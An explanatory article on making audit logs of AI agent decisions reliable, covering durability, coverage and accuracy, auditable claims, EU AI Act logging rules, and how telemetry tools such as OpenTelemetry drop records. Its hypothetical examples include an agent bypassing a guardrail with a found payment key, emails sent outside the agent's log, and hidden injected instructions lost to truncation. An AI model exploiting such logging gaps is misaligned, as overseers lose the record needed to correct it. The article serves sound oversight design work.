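# Making oversight logs of AI system decisions reliable enough to audit

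## What an oversight log is and how it can fail

An oversight log is an organisation's record of what its AI system decided and what its guardrails allowed or blocked, kept so that other people can check it later. A guardrail is any check that allows, blocks or changes a model's input, output or action. The subject has grown as AI agents have spread. Agents are programs, usually driven by a language model, that act by calling tools, for instance to query a database, send an email or pay a customer. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Many operators build their oversight log on telemetry, the operational data that engineers collect for debugging and monitoring. Telemetry usually comes with no guarantee that any given item will arrive.

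*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example. An agent asks to refund 450 dollars, the guardrail allows it, and the agent pays. Then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the refund. The records form a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the record before it. After the restart, the chain still passes its check because the crash only shortened it. An auditor trying to find out who authorized the refund would see neither a record of it nor any sign that one is missing.

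Shaw offers this as an illustration, but in an experiment in the same paper, a database set to confirm writes before they reached the disk lost decisions in the same way. In the example, nobody attacked the system and the guardrail worked. The refund may even have been the right decision, but there is no longer any way to show that.

### From the event to the auditor

In Shaw's system, the decision point, which is the service that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, writes its record directly to the database. A record sent as telemetry passes through more steps, and the software at each step reports success, but "success" means something quite different from one step to the next.

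The refund record begins as an object in the memory of the decision point's process. When the program's logging call returns, it has only passed the object to the logging library. If the process crashes at that point, the record is lost.

The record then goes into a local buffer, because sending records one at a time is slow. This buffer is often just more memory in the same process, so a queued record is no safer from a crash, and it can also be lost if the buffer fills up. The policy engine Open Policy Agent holds its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest ones when the buffer reaches its limit, as Shaw notes. A buffer on disk is better, because a record written to a file will survive a crash of the process. But a successful write normally means only that the operating system has copied the data into its own cache, so the record will survive a power cut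 only once the program has forced the cache out to disk, which is called a flush.

Of the statuses a record can have along the route, "sent" probably establishes the least. A program's send call can return as soon as its own operating system has taken the bytes, before anything has left the machine. TCP, the protocol that carries most such traffic, confirms only that the operating system at the other end received the bytes, and the program there may still crash before it reads them. Confirming more than that requires a reply from the receiving program.

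That program is usually a collector, which takes in records from many services, groups them and passes them on. When it replies "accepted", the record may be in the collector's memory, on its disk, or already in the store behind it. This depends on the software and how the operator configured it, and the reply can look the same in every case. A sender that deletes its own copy after receiving this reply can lose the record if the collector fails before passing it on. Operators can also set a collector to keep only some records, such as one in ten, and discard the rest.

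At the store, "committed" ought to mean that the record would survive a crash. With the default settings of PostgreSQL, the database in Shaw's system, it does: a commit returns only after the database has flushed its recovery log to disk. Under a different setting, asynchronous commit, the same word comes back earlier, and a server crash in the next few hundred milliseconds can erase a transaction that the database has already reported as committed. This is where the refund record disappears. (And a flushed record still sits on one machine until something copies it elsewhere.)

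Auditors usually search an index instead of reading the store directly. Search software fills the index from the store, often with some delay. The software may reject a record if a field has the wrong format, such as an amount written as text where the index expects a number, and searches will then miss that record even though it exists.

Finally, the auditor queries the log, perhaps for all refunds above $400 on a certain afternoon. The results depend on the time zone, the auditor's permissions, any row limit, and whether the operator has already archived or deleted records of that age. An empty result might mean that the agent made no such refund, or that the record was lost at an earlier stage.

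The agent receives none of these confirmations unless someone designs the system to send them. A system's acknowledgement point is the moment when it notifies its caller that it has made a decision or stored a record. In the refund example, the agent acted on the "allow" from the decision point, which arrived before the record was safe, so the money was gone even if the record was later lost.

### Debugging logs and audit records

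An engineer who wants to know why a service is slow can work from a sample. A log of one request in a hundred still shows the pattern, and losing a few thousand lines in a traffic spike does little harm. Logging systems are therefore usually designed to drop records rather than stall the product, which seems right for debugging. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs that Shaw describes, explicitly follows this rule. It must never stall the agent or make it fail, and it drops events under a declared policy when it cannot reach its collector.

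An audit record has to support conclusions about particular events, and often the conclusion that an event did not happen. For example, if a log shows no refunds above an agent's limit in March, the auditor can be only as confident that the agent made none as they are that such a refund would have been recorded. A debugging log doesn't provide that assurance. The auditor also can't treat its missing records as random and correct for them. Buffers overflow under heavy load and crashes destroy the newest records first, so the gaps tend to fall in the periods that someone will later ask about.

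An operator may also benefit from a missing entry in a log that an outsider reads, whereas engineers who read their own debugging logs want them to be right. The outsider has to allow for that incentive even when the operator is honest.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes the audit record as "evidence production designed for the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder". Adding a compliance tag to ordinary logging does not produce such a record. Tallam asks that every decision leave a complete, tamper-evident record that a reader can reconstruct even from partial information. The supporting measurements come from a reference implementation of the policy engine's core, and Tallam leaves the evaluation of a full system with a live agent to later work.

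An operator can write the refund to both kinds of log. The debugging copy can include timings and error traces and expire after two weeks, which is a problem only if no other copy exists.

### Five properties, five failures

A log needs several properties to be reliable, and it can have some without the others. The refund record can lack any of them.

| Property | Meaning | How the refund record fails |
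|---|---|---|
| Durability | A stored record survives a crash of the process or machine that wrote it. | The database confirms the write, crashes, and restarts without the refund. |
| Completeness | Every event that should have a record has one. | A full buffer discards the record on its way to the database. Nothing crashes. |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed or removed a record since the system wrote it. | A week later, someone with database access changes 450 dollars to 45. |
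| Coverage | The share of the AI system's actions that pass through the component that checks and records them. | The agent finds a payment key and pays the refund directly, so the guardrail never sees it. |
| Accuracy | The record matches what happened. | The record shows 450 dollars and the agent paid 540. |

Completeness depends on durability, so the crash in Shaw's example violates both properties. But a durable log can still be incomplete if some records were never written to it.

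Coverage is easy to confuse with completeness. If a guardrail records every request it receives and a tenth of a company's refunds bypass it, its log is complete for the requests it received but covers only nine tenths of the refunds. Testing only the logging code would not reveal this gap. Shaw separates the two by assuming that every governed call passes through the decision point and measuring only whether the calls are recorded reliably. These results are useful, but they apply to a real deployment only to the extent that the assumption holds there.

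According to Shaw, most work on such records focuses on integrity, meaning whether someone could alter or delete them without being noticed. This protects only the records that reached the log. The design of the Agent Flight Recorder, another system that Shaw reviews, guarantees the integrity of recorded events but "not that all events reach the recorder". An auditor sees the same gap whether someone deleted a record or a crash erased it, but the remedies are different, so it is useful to keep the terms separate.

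Accuracy is the hardest of the five to judge, because it depends on what the reader thinks the record describes. Suppose the decision point stores "allow" for the refund, but its answer gets lost on the way to the agent, which never pays. The record is accurate as an account of the decision but false as an account of a payment. Shaw found enough cases like this to warn that an auditor cannot take "recorded" to mean "ran". To learn whether the money moved, the auditor also needs evidence from the payment side and a way to match it with the decision. An operation ID, a unique identifier that the request, the decision, the payment and their records all carry, makes that match possible.

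A log can also be inaccurate about which rules the system checked. Some guardrail rules need a running count, such as the number of refunds an agent has made today. When the cache that held these counts was down, Shaw's system still decided requests for its less strict roles without applying those rules. It recorded the rules as "not evaluated", because marking them as passed would have been wrong.

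### Who reads the log

A log supports oversight by recording decisions, but it cannot stop them. In the refund example, only the guardrail could have done that. Even a perfect record of a bad refund changes nothing until someone with the power to act reads it. Tallam traces the case for keeping a log anyway to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles, which includes the idea that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

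The operator is usually the most frequent reader. It uses the log to answer a customer's complaint, to adjust a guardrail that blocks too much, or to notice that an agent has started to misbehave. The operator normally writes the log too, so other readers need grounds to trust it. The operator may also have only some of the relevant records. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open source projects share responsibility for managing the risks of agents. For one refund, the model's developer might have the output, while the shop has the guardrail's verdict and a payment company has the record of the transfer.

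Incident investigators work backwards from the harm, so they care most about the last records before the failure, which are the first to be lost in a crash. Regulators tend to arrive much later and may see only an export of the log. They have a legal basis for asking for it, since the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

Outside assessors working within AI companies are a newer group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was beginning to get "employee-like access". Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access to its information because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees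 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six people have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* grants them some of the resources the company's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from that document that list model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. METR also has access to something close to an oversight log, the misalignment monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from rewards).

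People disagree about how deep this access goes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same article, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad calls the access deep and says it includes some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

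An audit's findings depend on the quality of the underlying records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls during internal deployment. If the team finds no attempts, there may have been none, or OpenAI's systems may not have recorded enough of the models' internal use to show them. Unrestricted access to the existing records would not settle which.

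## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

An operator has to decide what to log before anything has gone wrong, without knowing what an auditor will ask. Recording everything is expensive and accumulates a lot of personal data, while recording whatever engineers find convenient leaves gaps. The operator can instead start from a claim it makes about its system and work out which records would show whether the claim is true. Zhao (2026) develops a method for doing this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

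### What makes a claim auditable

By Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it comes with four things:

- the policy that the agent must follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict

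The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these four elements, so there is no point in opening the log to check it. They have to be in place before the verdict, as in accountants' assurance engagements, from which Zhao adapts the definition. Otherwise an operator could look at the records and then pick a version of the claim that they don't contradict.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record was missing. Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. For example, one email that broke the policy is enough to contradict the claim, but a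 thousand compliant emails don't support it unless the auditor can rule out an unrecorded violation. Zhao proves, under an explicit set of assumptions, that the audited party's own log can never rule this out by itself.

### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao works through this claim for a firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The original wording doesn't specify a policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under this policy, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

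This is narrower than the original sentence. It excludes emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A customer who read "a person approves every external email" would probably not have guessed either limit.

The agent, the authorization server, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through write the records. The agent's configuration includes an approval step and shows that the agent may email any domain, but it can't show what the agent sent in March.

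One email, tx-19, clearly complied. The agent's record names a grant, and the server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash.

The agent sent another email, tx-23, to a press address. Its record includes a confirmation from the chat interface but lists no grant, and the server's log has none that fits. This email broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the record shows only that the agent's own interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, and P-7 requires more than that. Someone who thinks a click should be enough is objecting to the policy. The verdict also depends on the server's log being complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant. If the log might have lost a grant, failing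 to find one there doesn't show that none was issued.

The agent's record for email tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. An auditor therefore can't determine whether the email was a violation. Reporting one would treat missing records as evidence that a violation occurred. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

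Finally, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log has only three. The log is signed and hash-chained and passes its checks. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant for this email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sent. The case therefore stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

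Zhao invented these records for teaching and ran no agent, and nobody has yet tested whether the method helps auditors reach better verdicts. It is probably most useful to people designing logs, because every undecidable verdict shows them something specific the operator should have recorded.

### The fields a record needs

The same reasoning gives a list of fields for the refund agent. Each field is there because some question becomes undecidable without it.

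| Field | What to store | Undecidable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation ID | One identifier shared by the request, the decision, the payment and their records | Which payment did this "allow" lead to? |
| Sequence number | The writer's running count, with a new run identifier after each restart | Is a record missing between these two? |
| Exact arguments | Amount, currency, order and recipient, as requested and as executed | Did the agent pay the amount that the guardrail allowed? |
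| Model and policy versions | The exact version of each, and of the tool definitions | Was the refund limit 400 or 500 dollars at the time? |
| Guardrail results | One result per rule: passed, failed, error or "not evaluated" | Did the system check the daily limit? |
| Approver | The account, and the grant it approved | Did a person approve this refund? |
| Outcome | Succeeded, failed or unknown, with the payment company's reference | Did the customer get the money? |
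| Times | When the event happened and when the system recorded it, with the clock used | Did the approval come before the payment? |

Log entries can easily leave out an action's arguments, such as the amount of a refund. The entry "refund: allowed" is the same for $45 and $4,500, and an approval that doesn't include the amount could be used for either. Zhao found this gap in a current internet draft on agent authorization, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. Since a guardrail can also change an action, the record needs to include the arguments both before and after the guardrail's check.

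A version label is useful only as long as somebody keeps what it refers to. If a record cites version 3 of the refund policy and the operator has overwritten that version, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed it, so the operator has to keep the policy text at least as long as the records that cite it. A hosted model's general name can refer to different models over time, so the log should record the most specific version identifier available. Zhao also wants the log to include the versions of tool definitions and of controls such as the approval step, because a change to any of these can alter what an agent does even if its model stays the same.

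If a guardrail log records only an overall "allow", an auditor cannot tell which rules the system applied. Shaw's system marked skipped rules as "not evaluated". A blank field could also have meant that the rule didn't exist yet or that the logging code had a bug.

Sequence numbers reveal some lost records but not all. A jump from record 1041 to 1043 needs explaining, though it may be harmless, since a database can use up a number on a transaction that it later cancels. If a crash destroys the last ten records, the numbers end earlier and there is no gap. A record lost on its way to the store also leaves no gap if the system assigns numbers only on arrival. The program that writes the record therefore has to assign the number before the record enters any buffer that could drop it.

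A decision record written before a payment can't include the outcome, so the outcome needs a second record with the same operation ID. If the payment call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the money moved. The accurate entry is then "unknown", followed by another record once someone has checked with the payment company.

Times are harder still to interpret when they come from several machines. In Zhao's case, the approval of tx-19 is recorded four seconds before its delivery, but the two times come from different clocks. If those clocks could disagree by five seconds, the times alone would not show that the approval came first, as P-7 requires. The log should therefore record which clock each time comes from and how far off it might be.

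In Zhao's view, no record can show what the approver understood or who is legally responsible. For human oversight in general, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, lists as evidence a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It rejects the organizational chart that companies tend to offer instead. Most of the listed evidence belongs in a procedure document, and the log needs only to refer to the version in force.

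### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain uses, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A shop's refund agent would probably be in neither group.

The core duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must be able to capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring it once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each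 use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format or specific fields for any other high-risk system.

Article 19(1) requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep its automatically generated logs (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places a nearly identical duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

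Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the provider of a hosted system holds all the logs, the deployer may have little to keep. It would then depend on its contract with the provider for any evidence about its own refunds or hiring decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It cites late technical standards as one reason. A system already in use before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that deploys a hiring system before December 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may therefore never have to meet the logging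 requirement.

The six-month minimum looks short compared with the time the same regulation allows for enforcement. The regulation gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, direct authority over some systems, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms. The office has five years to act after an infringement, or after the infringement ends if it is continuing. It can also order a company to retain all the data the office needs to assess compliance, but by then the company may have lawfully deleted logs older than six months.

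### What the law leaves open

Articles 12, 19 and 26 contain no rules on how records travel from the system to the store, how many may be lost on the way, sampling, full buffers, or what the system should do when logging fails. They also don't require a record to be durable before the action takes effect. On a literal reading, a system that drops a tenth of its records in every traffic peak still "technically allows" automatic recording. The retention duties don't clearly fill this gap, since they apply to logs that the system generated, and it is unclear whether a record that existed for half a second in a buffer counts as generated.

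A regulator could read Article 12 more strictly. Logging must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and enable the recording of events that reveal risks. A log that regularly loses the records from just before a crash arguably fails to meet these requirements. The stricter reading seems better, but the duty is not yet in force, so no operator should count on either reading. Zhao's objection would remain even under the strict reading, because Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

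### The two draft standards

Two standards, neither of them final, are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and connects it to Article 12. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division is deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical content and the European one mapping it to the law. That mapping creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a company following the European standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The presumption takes effect only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

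Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft, and Zhao dates its latest step within that stage to 28 August. The European draft opened for comment on 28 May 2026, and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. CEN, the European standards committee, lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the Annex III rules begin.

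CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, describes a log entry as typically holding a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and perhaps a severity level. Timestamps must be as accurate as the type of event requires, and entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. Which events to log depends on risk, and the logs must represent those events accurately. The developer must also document and justify many choices, including timestamp accuracy and any limits on memory or storage.

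One item in that list requires the documentation to specify how the system handles failures, and the draft gives the example of log memory overloading. This goes beyond what Article 12 requires. However, the item covers only the documentation, so a developer could satisfy it by writing "when memory is full, the system discards the oldest records", which would at least let an auditor know to expect missing records.

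According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the required contents of a log in that draft centre on errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. Timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs provide context. Engineers need all of this, but a wrongful refund may involve no error. If the agent requests the refund, the guardrail allows it and the payment succeeds, the only useful evidence is the amount, the policy version and the approver. An operator that logs only the listed items could therefore have a poor record of refunds that succeeded but should have been refused, even if it documents failed refunds very well. VDE also reports that the draft requires persistent storage and secure backups for logs kept for legal reasons.

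The European draft of May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), seems closer to what an auditor needs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or provider to verify two things: that it matched the version placed on the market, and that it stayed within its intended purpose. An event can also be an expected change that did not occur, so an approval that never arrived could have a record of its own. (Readers should watch the vocabulary, as the draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than the sense used here.)

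Its retention rule may matter more than the six months in the Act. If any identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For a system that helps diagnose slow-growing cancers, that could mean many years.

### How much text to keep

Another question is whether the log should include the full text of prompts and outputs. This text is the most sensitive material in most AI systems, and often the most informative. Suppose the refund agent paid 450 dollars because a customer's message contained hidden instructions to the model. An investigator could find those instructions in the full text, but couldn't distinguish this refund from any other using only the fields in the table above.

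There are also strong reasons not to keep full conversations. People type medical details, passwords and complaints about named colleagues into chat windows, and a log of full conversations puts all of this in one place, where employees can browse it and attackers can steal it. EU data protection law limits personal data to what a stated purpose needs, for no longer than it needs. That law sets no fixed period for prompts, so the operator has to justify its own. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But both of the Act's retention articles make an exception for data protection law, so the minimum doesn't automatically allow an operator to keep every prompt for six months. If the operator does put full prompts in the log of a high-risk system, the minimum presumably covers them too, which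 is a reason to decide where prompts go before logging begins.

Zhao proposes keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long. This works well for claims that the operator has written down in advance, but incidents tend to raise other questions. According to the introduction to the 2025 international draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment improves later records, but it can't recover text that the operator never kept.

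Hashes can partly substitute for stored files. In the email case, the log held a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment itself, which was enough to show that the gateway delivered the approved file. Anyone who still has the file can repeat the check. But a hash can't show whether a document contained a client's home address, and it shows almost nothing once every copy of the file is gone.

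A hash also doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. Refunds below 1,000 dollars have only 100,000 possible values, counting in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second and look for the match. The same attack works on email addresses if the attacker has a customer list, and on phone numbers, since a modern graphics card can quickly hash ten billion candidates. Adding a random value to each hash helps only if the attacker doesn't know that value. The usual remedy is to use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and to store the key away from the log. To check a hashed value, an auditor then needs the key or someone trusted to use it. The operator can still connect the hash to a person, so it should generally keep treating the hash as personal data.

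Summaries keep more of the meaning. A summary such as "Customer reported a broken kettle and asked for a full refund" is useful to a reader and contains little private information. But if a model writes the summary, it may leave out an odd sentence that later turns out to have been the attack, and nobody can check for this after the operator deletes the original. Such a summary therefore deserves less weight than the original text.

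Some organisations sign zero-retention contracts, under which a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after returning the answer, usually with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. For a hospital or a law firm, this may be the only acceptable way to use a hosted model, and it removes one place the data could leak from. But it also makes the deployer's log harder to check. If the log shows that the model recommended a refund, and someone suspects that an employee edited the entry, the provider has no copy to compare it with. The contract still allows the deployer to keep its own log, but the deployer has to record the exchange before the text is lost.

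A reasonable compromise is to keep the decision fields for years and the full text for a short time, with the text encrypted and under separate access rules. The operator stores the text outside the hash chain, which holds only a keyed hash of it, so deleting the text doesn't break the chain. A complaint or a blocked action pauses the deletion. For the refund agent, the operator might keep the fields for two years and the conversation for 30 days. The weakness is that if someone discovers a problem on day 31, the operator can show that the agent paid 450 dollars under version 3 of the policy, but not what the customer wrote to get it.

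## How ordinary telemetry loses records

The telemetry that many operators use to send records from the agent to the store is often fire-and-forget, meaning a program hands over a record and carries on without learning whether it arrived. Some designs made specifically for governing agents have a similar weakness. Shaw cites several that write audit records in the background or let actions go ahead when logging fails.

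### How fire-and-forget logging works

OpenTelemetry is an open source project that publishes standards and code libraries for collecting telemetry. Under its specification for logs, the record of a refund decision would travel like this:

1. The guardrail creates the record and calls the library's logging function.
2. The library puts the record in a queue in the memory of the same process. The call returns no value and should neither block nor raise an error, so the guardrail can't tell whether anything went wrong.
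3. The guardrail answers "allow", and the agent pays the refund.
4. About a second later, a background task takes up to 512 records from the queue and passes them to an exporter, the component that sends them over the network.
5. The exporter reports success or failure to the background task. Nothing passes this result back to the guardrail.

How many records a failure destroys depends largely on the default settings. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets the defaults for spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a tool call. Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* lists the defaults for the decision logs of Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that Shaw's system uses.

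| Default | OpenTelemetry logs | OpenTelemetry spans | Open Policy Agent decision logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue limit | 2,048 records | 2,048 spans | None |
| Delay between sends | 1 second | Up to 5 seconds | 5 to 10 minutes |
| When the queue is full | Drops records | Drops spans | Drops the oldest events, if the operator has set a limit |
| When a send fails | Drops the batch | Drops the batch | Returns the batch to the queue |

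### Full queues, crashes and failed sends

A queue fills up when records arrive faster than the exporter can send them, often because the network or the collector has slowed down. OpenTelemetry's libraries then drop records by default. In the Go version, a comment in *batch_span_processor.go* points developers to the BlockOnQueueFull option, which makes the program wait for space instead.

Open Policy Agent sets no size limit on its buffer by default. It drops its oldest events only if the operator has set a limit or switched to a different type of buffer, which holds 10,000 events. The unlimited buffer prevents drops in a short outage, but in a long one it could grow until the process runs out of memory and crashes, which would destroy every record still in the buffer.

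With the default settings, a crash can destroy about a second of OpenTelemetry logs, but five to ten minutes of Open Policy Agent decisions. If the guardrail makes one refund decision every two seconds, a crash just before an upload would erase 150 to 300 of them. The operator can shorten the upload interval or set uploads to "immediate".

OpenTelemetry's standard processors export only finished spans, which is a problem for long-running agents. If an agent crashes ten minutes into a task, the span for that task is never exported. Spans for earlier tool calls may survive, but the span for the call in progress, probably the one an investigator most wants, is lost.

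Records can also disappear when nothing crashes. Some cloud platforms start a function for each request and may suspend it after it responds, before the background task has sent any records. OpenTelemetry provides the ForceFlush call for these platforms, which is meant to make the library send all pending records immediately. But the specification defines the call as a hint. If the call has a time limit, the library must respect it even if that means skipping some exports.

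If a send fails, the exporter may retry it, but the standard queue processors should not. By default, the library cancels an export after 30 seconds. Once the exporter reports failure, the library must drop the whole batch. OpenTelemetry's example of a failure is a batch containing bad data that the exporter can't convert for sending, so one malformed record could cause the loss of as many as 511 good ones.

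Open Policy Agent keeps failed batches for longer. According to its *Decision Logs*, it puts the batch back in the queue when the log server returns an error, and increases the delay before trying again. The records can survive an outage if the process keeps running and the buffer has room.

### Sampling, size limits and rate limits

Operators also discard records on purpose, often to save money. With sampling, the library records only a share of operations. An example in OpenTelemetry's tracing specification keeps every checkout, no health checks and 10% of everything else. If the refund agent counts as "everything else", nine in ten of its runs are not recorded. If it pays three unauthorized refunds in separate runs, the chance that the sample misses all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

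The sampler decides whether to record an operation when it starts, before anyone can know if it will go wrong. An OpenTelemetry setting still in development applies this decision to logs too, dropping any log record that belongs to an unsampled trace (the set of spans from one request). With that setting on, an engineer who lowers the sampling rate to cut the tracing bill also removes log records, perhaps without realizing it.

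Open Policy Agent lets operators write rules for which decisions to leave out of its log. One example in its documentation discards every request that a particular policy allowed. Under such a rule, a refund log would contain only the refunds that the guardrail refused.

Telemetry may omit or truncate long prompts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that libraries leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because this text is sensitive and often large. If the operator turns recording on, a message may still exceed the limits of the system that stores the telemetry, and libraries may offer an option to truncate it. If a customer attaches a 40-page complaint letter with hidden instructions to the agent on page 38, and the library keeps only the first few thousand characters, the record will omit those instructions and look like an ordinary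 complaint.

For production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. That avoids the size limit, but it adds a second delivery that can fail. (The project has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, so details may have changed.)

The number of items is also limited. By default, a span holds at most 128 events, which are timestamped notes attached to it. If a developer records each tool call as an event on the span for the whole run, an agent that makes 200 calls can lose the last 72. The library should print a warning in its own log, but at most once per span.

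Open Policy Agent limits uploads to 32,768 bytes after compression. If an event is too large, the software can remove the saved results of functions whose answers vary, such as web requests, and send the rest. If the refund policy looked up the order in another system, the record would still show "allow", but an auditor could no longer see the order data that led to it.

According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that gives customers access to AI models, includes text of up to 100 KB in the log entry and puts anything larger in a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage. An operator that sends logs only to CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, must also provide an S3 location to keep the larger texts. Bedrock's logging is off by default, and when turned on it covers only one of the service's endpoints, the network addresses that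 programs call. If a developer switches an agent to another endpoint, its calls stop appearing in the log even though log delivery hasn't failed.

Rate limits discard records when too many arrive at once. A busy collector may refuse new records and leave the sender to retry while the sender's own queue fills up. Open Policy Agent can also cap the number of decisions it logs per second and drop the rest. According to its documentation, this setting is for cases where decisions arrive faster than the log server can accept them. But an attacker who has found a way to trick the refund agent may well send many requests quickly, and the limit would then drop some of the records that matter most.

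### Logs that come with no delivery guarantee

Some cloud services deliver logs only on a "best-effort" basis. One example is S3's access log, which lists requests for stored files and could show which documents an agent read. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* explains that most requests produce a record, usually within a few hours, but that a record may arrive much later, twice or not at all. AWS describes losses as rare but cautions that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". The log may also omit some requests made in the first hour after logging is turned on.

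AWS also notes that the usage reports in its billing console may include requests that never appear in the access log. An auditor could use these reports to spot a gap, but probably not to find out which file the agent read. The documentation for CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, has a similar best-effort warning.

Losses like these aren't necessarily random. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, an access log may omit some requests that arrive when a customer is well over its account's rate limits, and some that fail because of internal errors. Many of these requests don't show up in the service's metrics either, so a dashboard wouldn't necessarily reveal the gap.

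### Errors that nobody sees

Developers usually write logging code to catch its own errors so that a bug in the logging doesn't bring down the product. Careless logging code catches every error and does nothing with it. For example, if a developer renames the "amount" field and the logging code fails whenever it looks for the old name, the agent continues to pay refunds but no new records are added to the log.

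A count of dropped records helps if someone sees it. The Rust version of OpenTelemetry's library counts dropped logs and reports the total at shutdown (*batch log processor.rs*), so a crash could destroy the count along with the queue. Open Policy Agent's *Status* shows an example of a status report with a similar counter, which lets the operator learn of drops while the process is still running.

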